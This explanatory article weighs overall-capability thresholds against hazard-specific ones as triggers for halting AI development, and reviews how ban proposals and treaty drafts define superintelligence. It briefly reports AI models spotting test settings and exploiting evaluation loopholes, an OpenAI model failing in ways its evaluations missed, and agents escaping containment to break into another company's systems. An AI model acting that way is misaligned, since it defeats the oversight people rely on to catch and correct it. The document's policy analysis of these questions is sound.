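# General intelligence and superintelligence thresholds as triggers for halting AI development

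## What is a trigger based on overall capability?

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would let developers keep building stronger systems until a stated condition is met, then require them to stop. A *halt* here means a stop to training more capable AI systems, agreed on by several states or developers. A *trigger* is the condition that requires the halt. An overall-capability trigger depends on how capable a system is in general. It might refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI roughly as able as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, or to superintelligence, which is AI far more able than people at nearly all of them. A hazard-specific trigger depends on one dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

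Some people in the industry support an overall limit. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. The first of those details is how developers make a model, because its ability changes from one stage of development to the next.

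### How developers make and test a model

Work on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, starts with pretraining. Developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With text, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction a little better. The result is a base model. Its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is its average error in predicting text it did not see in training, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) as training a compressor on a very large body of data. Pretraining produces new abilities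 that nobody designed one by one and that researchers find hard to predict.

Next, in post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on a check of whether the answer is right. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. This training also produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

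A few years ago, fine-tuning usually took around 1 per cent as much computation as pretraining, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They also cited estimates that post-training methods could improve a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability, according to figures from Kaplan reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

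Pachocki treats the later techniques as elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of, though he grants that the boundary between the stages can blur. Developers then put the model inside a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act over many steps. One model therefore has several levels of ability, depending on whether someone tests it bare, after post-training or inside a harness.

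Most such testing relies on benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a set of test items, which developers should keep out of the training data, and a metric that sums up performance on them, usually as a single number. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes the test as running without direct human intervention. According to *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), constant conditions allow a tester to attribute any difference in scores to the systems themselves. By the end of 2025, leading models scored over 90 per cent on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level examinations, and over 80 per cent on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Such scores are misleading when test items have leaked into the training data, and even without leaks they apply only to questions like those in the set. As a result, performance in tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk outside them, a problem the *International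 AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between strong models once scores come close to the maximum. Pachocki writes that the benchmarks in use at the time of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 had largely saturated by GPT-4.

### What a halt would stop

A halt applies to training, so developers would not make the next, stronger model, but people would keep the chatbots they have. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called in 2023 for a pause on the largest training runs. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not seek a ban on AI research as a whole or on systems already on the market, and that its request concerned "a very small pool of actors".

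Holding back a finished model is different from halting development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on the inputs to development, such as computing power, from rules that make laboratories test new models for longer before release. Release rules don't slow the growth of capability, since laboratories keep building in the meantime. A developer can also use an unreleased model internally, where outsiders see very little of it.

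In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks that year and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report. Neither stop amounted to a halt, because each company acted alone. The two stops also covered different stages of development. Delaying new pretraining alone leaves a developer free to continue reinforcement learning on its existing models, which has produced much of the recent progress. An agreement to halt would have to list the stages it covers.

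### The five parts of a trigger

Heim and Koessler argue that a policymaker who imposes requirements on general-purpose AI models has to settle five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric picks those models out, which value of the metric marks the start of the risk, and which requirements then apply. A halt among rivals needs a slightly different list. "Human level" means little until someone names the humans, and no single regulator stands above all the parties. A complete trigger has these parts:

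1. The quantity measured, for example a benchmark score, the length of task a system can finish, or the computation that went into training it.
2. The value of that quantity that counts as crossing the line.
3. The comparison group, meaning the people against whom testers set the system. It could be the median adult, skilled professionals or the best human in each field.
4. The body that decides whether a system has crossed.
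5. The consequence: what the parties must stop, for how long, and on what terms they may start again.

The European Union's AI Act contains a rule with most of these parts, though it does not require a halt. The quantity is training compute, the total number of operations a computer performs to train the model, and the threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations. The rule has no comparison group because it does not measure the model against people. A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Compute serves here as a proxy for capability because it is easier to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that thresholds on compute, capability and risk serve different purposes, and that a compute threshold should not feed directly into high-stakes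 decisions.

The nearest real case of a hazard-specific threshold comes from 2025, when several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Each developer judged its own models, and training continued. A hazard-specific trigger for a halt would apply the same test, but training would stop if a developer could not rule out such help.

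OpenAI's November 2026 proposal concerns general capability. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They argue that a system vastly beyond human understanding might escape human control even if it were perfectly aligned, meaning that it acted as its makers intended. They favour measuring capability by perplexity, the predictive measure that Pachocki reports, together with other evaluations. Pachocki asks the industry for a first limit but does not propose a number. The limits are relative to "people", but OpenAI does not specify which people. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards, and at the first one the proof should centre on monitorability, roughly how well humans can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI does not say who would decide whether a developer has met these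 requirements, and InfoCom notes that the company leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments might play. OpenAI also concedes, in a passage that appears in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, that interpreting such standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The best-known request for a stop on grounds of general ability came earlier, on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It called for a "public and verifiable" pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use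 the time to write shared safety protocols that outside auditors could check. The institute's staff drafted the letter in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and it has gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

Of the five parts, the drafters specified the consequence best. They named the activity to stop and a minimum duration, although they did not say whether training could resume if the six months ended before anyone had agreed on protocols. They did not specify the quantity, since they left "powerful" undefined, as Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time. A few days later, the institute responded in its FAQ that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could, for example, apply to runs above some threshold, but it gave no figure. Elsewhere in the FAQ, the pause covers models "larger than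 GPT-4". Size is a third possible quantity, because size, training computation and ability do not always rise together.

The letter does not specify a quantity to measure, so it cannot set a threshold value. Its argument mentions systems that are becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", but it defines the threshold by comparison with another AI model, not with a group of humans. It also names no body to decide whether a system has crossed the threshold, and although it calls for a verifiable pause, it does not say who would verify it.

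GPT-4 has become outdated as a reference point. Pachocki's chart shows the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 is at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the most recent models below 0.8. Most of that decline came late. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published points. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

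In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss, although almost three years separate them. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A pause that defined power by pretraining loss would therefore have barely affected OpenAI's releases in those years, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, while one that defined it by skill at mathematics would have caught the first reasoning models. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's numbers, and Mowshowitz mentions a worry that a change in the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, may have distorted the series. Even if the numbers are wrong, a trigger based on overall capability would still be ambiguous, because "powerful" can be measured in ways that disagree.

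By the end of 2026, the leading models had also passed GPT-4 on pretraining loss. A pause set at GPT-4's level and adopted now would forbid training systems weaker than those already on sale. One advantage of comparing AI with people instead is that human abilities change far more slowly than models do.

### Five tests for a proposed line

A proposed threshold for halting AI development can be judged on whether it is determinate, measurable, early enough, hard to game and acceptable to rivals. These criteria overlap with the features that Heim and Koessler look for in a regulatory metric, which include ease of measurement, resistance to circumvention, availability before development and outside verification. How strictly to apply the criteria depends on the stakes. Heim and Koessler would use crude proxies to trigger light, provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator, and reserve burdensome,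 definitive duties for metrics that track risk more closely. A halt is among the most burdensome duties a developer could face, so by their reasoning it calls for the second kind of metric, which is usually harder to measure.

A line is determinate if informed people who had all the facts about a system would agree on which side of the line it falls on. A line can be determinate even if no one can measure where a system falls, just as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is determinate on a road without cameras. Adding cameras would not make an instruction to "drive sensibly" any less vague.

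The measurement question is whether testers can establish the facts with existing tests at a reasonable cost. Elicitation, or drawing out a model's abilities, matters a great deal because doing it poorly produces scores that are too low. The model can also cause errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed.

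Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, because they plan such expensive runs in detail, but they can measure capability only once there is a model to test. A trigger set at the ability people fear would therefore come too late. The threshold has to be lower, by a margin that depends on how fast systems are improving and how long the parties take to stop.

A line is easy to game if a developer can stay on the permitted side of it without giving up the ability it is meant to limit. Heim and Koessler observe that a developer might adjust its score on a particular benchmark to avoid regulation while keeping the model almost as capable, but cannot cut training compute using the same methods without making the model weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the deliberately silly example of an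 extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which they say a developer could surely build. The model would predict ordinary text a little worse, so its loss would be higher. They still think a concrete metric is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, a document arguing that a system is safe.

Agreement among rivals depends partly on the other four and partly on trust. Each party has to believe that the line binds the others, so outsiders must be able to check compliance without exposing trade secrets. Each also has to expect that the line will not favour a competitor's way of building models, and OpenAI wants any shared standard to accommodate different technical approaches. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Pachocki writes that the company hesitated even to publish its perplexity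 figures because they show competitors more clearly where it stands.

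## Why halt on overall capability rather than on specific dangers?

A trigger for a specific danger is attractive because it is based on what people fear, and testers can look for that one ability and ignore everything else a model does. People who prefer a threshold on overall capability have to explain what a list of such dangers would miss.

### Abilities nobody tested for

Hazard tests start from a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, treats a threat model as a precondition for defining a dangerous capability. A set of tests is therefore only as complete as its designers' list of threats, and many of a model's abilities surprise its developers. In his November essay for OpenAI, Pachocki gives the example of GPT-4, which proved able to make good use of written intermediate steps. Only then did the company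 develop the training that led to reasoning models. He expects more "transformative capabilities" as pretraining improves, but he does not know what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

Something close to this happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Staff had limited access to a model trained for long-running tasks, and the company paused that access after the model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The episode is good evidence that a fixed set of tests misses things, although the failures were unwanted actions and not a new dangerous skill. OpenAI then built new evaluations from the failures and restored limited access. Someone who favours hazard tests could fairly call that a success, at least while people can recover from the first failure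 of each kind.

A general measure of capability removes the need to guess which ability will come next. It relies only on the pattern that new abilities tend to appear as overall capability rises, so the warning it gives is vague.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. Developers would carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval", they write in an essay reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. But if nobody can tell how dangerous a given model is, it is also hard to say what level of general ability should trigger a halt.

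### Hazards that rise together

A threshold on general capability would be a poor guide to specific dangers if each dangerous ability developed at its own pace. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely such abilities move together. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's general capability score.

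They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The rank correlation, which is 100 per cent for identical rankings and zero for unrelated ones, was 87.5 per cent for biology, 81.1 per cent for chemistry and 86.0 per cent for cybersecurity. The published figures are negative because the researchers counted less hazardous knowledge as a better result. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5 per cent between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance tests that measure much the same thing.

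These numbers support a broad trigger, with some large reservations. WMDP tests knowledge, and carrying out an attack takes more than that. The models also ranged from very small to fairly strong, which raises the correlation between almost any two tests. *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, contains the same caution about models released years apart. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its component benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. But in a principal component analysis of the raw scores, the first component captured only about half the variance, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Two models with the same index score could easily differ in something that matters.

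Developers can also deliberately break the link between overall capability and hazardous abilities. Ren and colleagues describe WMDP as a way to measure how well techniques such as unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model, suppress those abilities. A model that had lost its knowledge of pathogens could keep most of its general score, so a trigger based on overall capability would apply to it as before.

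### Systems beyond human understanding

The argument in OpenAI's post of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, would apply even if developers had dealt with every known hazard. Altman and Brockman propose that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", arguing that, even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They also propose that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

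Under the second principle, a developer with good enough safeguards may proceed. The first principle concerns the gap between AI and human capabilities, so it could hold back a developer even if its model had behaved well in every test. Hazard tests could not replace this principle, because the model may have no dangerous skill to find. OpenAI would let the limits change as confidence in safety techniques and human capabilities grow.

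The post links understanding to control but does not explain why. One plausible explanation is that people control a system by noticing when it goes wrong and correcting it, which requires following what it does. Once they can no longer follow it, the outcome depends on the system's aims being right and staying right. People might do well under that arrangement, but they would have no way to change it.

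A regulator worried that people will lose track of what models are doing could test for that directly instead of limiting general capability. OpenAI's monitorability requirement partly does this. But Pachocki expects the main methods of auditing alignment to get worse and models to get better at recognising tests. A model might then pass a monitorability test even though people could no longer track what it was doing, while a separate limit on capability would still apply.

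The question of how large a gap is too large remains open, and OpenAI leaves it to society. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported in November that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had warned of losing control over a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". But Pachocki wrote for OpenAI in September that an AI need not match or exceed every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous, and "just needs to surpass enough of them". On his account, a limit triggered only by superiority in every field would come too late.

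### Waiting for a warning sign

A trigger tied to a specific hazard takes effect only after testers find that hazard, and supporters of a full ban on superintelligence object to waiting that long. Andrea Miotti, founder of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that evaluations before release "fall far short" of the threat. He writes that these evaluations look for dangers such as cyberweapons, whereas a superintelligence would be an agent with its own objectives.

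He also argues that governments should act soon, while they could still monitor a ban. Training the most advanced systems currently takes data centres large enough to track by satellite, and chips that come almost exclusively from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Better algorithms and smaller hardware might make monitoring impossible within a few years, so a government that waited for proof of danger could no longer have the means to act on it. In September Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

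Others doubt that a warning would help. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines AI-caused pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that quite plausibly none of these would produce an adequate response. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, also from supporters of a ban, is less sure whether alarming events will come, but holds that "we are not prepared to take full advantage" of them. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that luck helped the world avoid nuclear disaster, and that nobody should count on the same luck with a technology beyond human control.

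The events of 2026 only partly support this pessimism. OpenAI agents escaped containment that summer and broke into another company's systems, and in September an Anthropic engineer resigned with a public warning about extinction. More than 70 British parliamentarians had called for a ban within three days of that warning, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. So warnings did move legislators, although Casar was still campaigning for the bill at the end of November.

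Like OpenAI, Miotti is interested in a threshold based on general capability, but he rejects OpenAI's idea that the threshold could be moved. He writes that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He would prohibit superintelligence and let other AI development continue.

### What a broad halt would forgo

Critics of broad triggers argue that people come to harm through particular abilities in particular uses, and that the same ability often has good uses too. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, notes that AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but the same systems could help researchers develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even a universal vaccine. A halt on general ability would also give up these vaccines. The essay also denies that intelligence is a single measurable quantity, and compares it to beauty or virtue.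 That objection bears on whether anyone could draw a broad line at all, while the vaccine objection would stand even if someone could.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow development but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams quotes his reasons, which are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, but Willison (2026) quotes him adding that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

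Supporters of a halt reply that it would postpone benefits without necessarily cancelling them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios that delaying superintelligence "gives society more time to prepare", and his co-author Thomas Larsen spoke of spreading its development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). How much is postponed also depends on where the threshold is set. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wanted the strictest scrutiny reserved for systems of unprecedented power and warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar", as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported. A high threshold would leave most useful AI alone but give less warning.

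Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not make clear whether he would welcome a pause that bound every relevant party, including China. If he would, his objection to a pause is about feasibility. Otherwise, it rests on his belief that developers can build AI safely, which Mowshowitz finds unexplained.

### Ability in tests and power in the world

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection, that crossing a line of general ability has no particular consequence. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), their essay in AI Snake Oil, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and affected the world at once. They argue that it would not be clear whether AGI had been achieved, and that its effects would be slow because businesses would need decades to adapt to it, as they did with electricity and computers.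 A company's announcement that it had built AGI would, in their view, be "not actionable".

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about safety on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is a property of the system itself, namely how well it solves the tasks people set it. Power is the ability to change the world, which depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do. However good a model is at medicine, for example, it cannot do a medical researcher's job unless people permit it to experiment on patients. They conclude that no level of capability makes loss of control unavoidable. In their view, companies can keep AI under human supervision at every level, business incentives favour doing so, and regulation can strengthen those incentives.

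The incidents of 2026 count against part of this argument. Agents that break out of a test environment have acquired access that nobody meant to give them, so the line between capability and power is less firm than the essay suggests. The slow spread of technology through the economy also offers little protection when the failure happens inside the laboratory, as it did in OpenAI's July case with only a handful of internal users. But OpenAI could still withdraw the model and add monitoring, the kind of human choice that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

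They doubt that AI systems could improve themselves without limit, but admit that they could be wrong, and so consider early warning systems for recursive self-improvement important. They say a definition of AGI would not provide that warning, because AGI might arrive long before such self-improvement or long after it. This argument supports a trigger based on one specific ability, doing AI research.

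### Knowing what to fix

When a model fails a test for a specific hazard, the developer learns what to fix, which it would not learn from the model crossing a threshold for general capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a biology threshold that a model crosses if it enables someone with only introductory experience to develop a biological weapon. The accompanying tests begin with benchmarks of biological knowledge, and the most ambitious one compares how well people perform safe laboratory work with and without the model's help. A developer whose model failed could remove the knowledge, block the requests or restrict access, then test again.

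In June 2026 Anthropic proposed legislation based on this approach. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified third parties would test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Loss of control and automated research are broad categories. A test for automated research covers much of what people mean by general ability, so a thorough list of hazards starts to resemble an overall-capability trigger.

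Hazard thresholds are also less exact than they look. Some companies have made if-then commitments, which are promises to take certain precautions if a model shows a certain ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes these commitments as often "relatively vague" and lacking extensive justification, but defends them as first versions that companies can improve with use. Revising commitments with use is sensible for a company's safety policy, but it is harder to accept as the basis of a halt among rivals, each of which would want to know beforehand exactly what it had agreed to.

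### What evidence would decide between them?

Researchers could test part of this dispute by comparing hazard scores among models of similar date and general ability. If the scores were also similar, a general capability threshold would catch the known dangers with few false alarms. If they varied widely, the threshold would stop some harmless models and miss dangerous ones. The correlations from *Safetywashing* cannot settle this because they come from too wide a range of models. Better data is scarce. According to *FUSE*, existing results on dangerous capabilities are specific to one vendor, limited to one capability, or reported separately in a form that nobody can combine into a single profile.

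Even if general scores closely matched the results of existing hazard tests, that would not show whether they predict untested abilities, since a good biology test would work as well as a general score for biology. A fairer trial would be to write a new hazard test after a group of models had come out, and see whether their old general scores predicted the results better than their old hazard scores did. This would reproduce the situation that worries supporters of broad triggers, in which a model has a dangerous ability that nobody has tested for.

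Neither kind of score is much guide to how a model will behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' inclination to misuse dangerous capabilities with their standing on LMArena, a ranking of general language ability, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that in biology the most capable models often had lower safety scores. On either finding, developers cannot count on more capable models to behave more safely, which strengthens the case for OpenAI's second principle whichever type of trigger the parties choose.

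The claim about control should be tested differently, by measuring how often human overseers catch a model's misbehaviour as its general ability increases. OpenAI states in a post that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, but it gives no figures. If monitoring got steadily worse with general ability in every developer's models, a shared limit on general ability would be reasonable. If some highly capable models stayed easy to monitor, a minimum standard for monitorability would fit the danger better and stop fewer developers.

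## How do proposals to ban superintelligence define it?

Most definitions of superintelligence go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 1998 essay he described an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he described one that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program meets neither definition, however well it plays, because it does only one thing. These definitions are clear enough for an essay or a book, but a ban needs more detail. Its drafters have to decide whether to compare the system with the best humans or with ordinary ones, how many fields it may fail in, how large its lead must be, and how to test for it.

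Campaigners and legislators have since written their own definitions. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* dates from October 2025 and had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. The institute's website now dates its press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, to March 2026. ControlAI's founder drafted a full treaty two years before the statement, in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*.

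The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, has produced two more drafts. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is a longer version.

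US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined superintelligence in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Two months earlier, Senator Mike Rounds had defined AGI in the bill *S. 2604* (2025).

| Text | Comparison group | Share of tasks | Margin over humans | Test supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly exceeds | None |
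| Future of Life Institute, statement | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly outperforms | None |
| Hardin, press release | All humans | Most cognitive tasks | Any | None |
| Miotti, treaty | "Human-level", no group named | Most or all domains | Any | None; computation as a proxy |
| Scher and colleagues, introduction | Humans | All cognitive tasks | Substantially smarter | None |
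| Scher and colleagues, Article II (same wording in the draft treaty) | Humanity as a whole, by implication | Not stated | Enough to destroy humanity | None; a presumption instead |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Humans | Most domains or tasks | None; matching is enough | None; a testing programme to follow |
| Rounds bill, on AGI | Humans | Most cognitive tasks | None; matching is enough | None |

### Whom a system must beat, and at what

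The statement and its press release would classify some systems differently. Suppose an AI did slightly better than any living person at three-quarters of cognitive tasks and worse than a child at the rest. It would be a superintelligence under the press release, which requires only that it outperform everyone at most tasks, but not under the statement, which requires a large lead at nearly all tasks. People signed a one-sentence demand for a prohibition that contains neither definition. The stricter one appears in a paragraph of context above that sentence.

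"All humans" can be read in two ways. It may mean each person individually, so that the system has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiation. It may also mean people working together, with their institutions and tools, which is a much higher standard. A system could outperform every individual scientist and still achieve less than the world's laboratories combined. A ban that used the individual reading would take effect earlier. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the press release, warned that frontier systems "could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within just a few years". That is a lower standard than either reading, and he did not call such systems superintelligent.

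The demand is also vague about when the prohibition would end. Governments could lift it once there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety. A later poll could measure public buy-in, but the signatories did not say what percentage would count as strong. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

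Miotti's treaty defines superintelligence as performance above human level "in most or all domains", but "most" and "all" are different thresholds. The treaty lists social skills, strategic thinking, scientific research and AI development only as domains "potentially" included, so the list doesn't resolve the ambiguity. This matters less than it might, because the treaty also bans AGI, which Miotti defines as human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. A system that exceeded human level in most domains would presumably already be banned as AGI, although the terms "human-level" and "wide variety" in that definition are no more exact.

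Rounds's Senate bill defined AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Hawley and Blumenthal's bill uses nearly the same phrase for one of three characteristics of *super*intelligence. The other two are that the AI can operate autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives, and that it can potentially modify itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control". A system must have all three, or be easy to modify so that it has them. The last provision matters because a model that can't work alone for days may gain that ability from a harness, the software built around it. The definition doesn't require a large lead over people, which Bostrom regarded as essential.

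### An ability that nobody can safely test

In their introduction, Scher and colleagues at MIRI use the familiar kind of definition, AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Article II of their agreement instead defines artificial superintelligence as an AI whose "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" would enable it to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

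This wording has some advantages over the others. It directly describes the danger that the drafters want to prevent, and it doesn't require anyone to list or count cognitive tasks. It would cover a system that could kill everyone, even if that system wrote poor poetry. It also settles whether "all humans" means individuals or people acting together, since the system would have to overcome humanity's combined defences.

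Nobody could confirm that a system met the definition. A system could pass a full test only by causing the catastrophe. Testers could have it attempt parts of the task, such as breaking into a simulated power grid, but they would then have to judge whether a system that can do the parts could do the whole. They could also ask it for a plan and have experts assess the plan, but if the system were much more capable than the experts, its plan might work even though they judged it unworkable.

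Whether a system "could" destroy humanity also depends on the world around it. Better vaccines or more secure networks might move a model below the threshold without any change to the model, and access to an automated laboratory might move it above. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the definition mixes capability with power. That is reasonable for describing what people should fear, but it is a bad basis for deciding whether an AI laboratory broke the rules at a given time.

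### How MIRI's presumption works

The drafters use the definition in a chain of rules that ends in something an inspector can check. They do not expect anyone to apply the definition directly.

Article I of the draft treaty prohibits states from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence (ASI) "by any means". It also prohibits them from permitting activities that "materially advance toward ASI", because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. Later articles describe those activities, mainly by limiting the computation that developers may use for training and by restricting research.

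Under *Article II*, development that lacks explicit authorisation from the treaty's agency and violates the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Both conditions must hold, so the presumption does not apply to an approved training run that exceeds the limits or to an unapproved run that stays within them.

An inspector who found a suspicious data centre would estimate how much computation the training run had used, compare it with the limit, and check whether the agency had granted permission. The inspector would not need to examine what the model could do. The developer could not rebut the presumption by arguing that it only wanted a better chatbot, because the clause has no provision for rebuttal. The developer would have to ask for an exemption beforehand or rely on the agreement's general process for resolving disputes.

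Scher and colleagues compare their prohibition with the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. That wording requires someone to establish what a weapon's designers intended, and the protocol does not try to prevent people from making such a laser by accident. Scher and colleagues consider this too weak for superintelligence, which a developer might create without meaning to. They instead presume that a developer is trying to build superintelligence based on the size of its training run and its lack of permission, so no one has to investigate its intentions.

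Article IV of the agreement would forbid an oversized training run even without the presumption. The presumption seems to make the violation more serious by treating a developer who exceeds a technical limit as though it were pursuing superintelligence, which the agreement exists to prevent. The drafters regard a single superintelligence as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so the presumption would make it easier for other states to justify strong countermeasures, which under the agreement can include disabling the chips.

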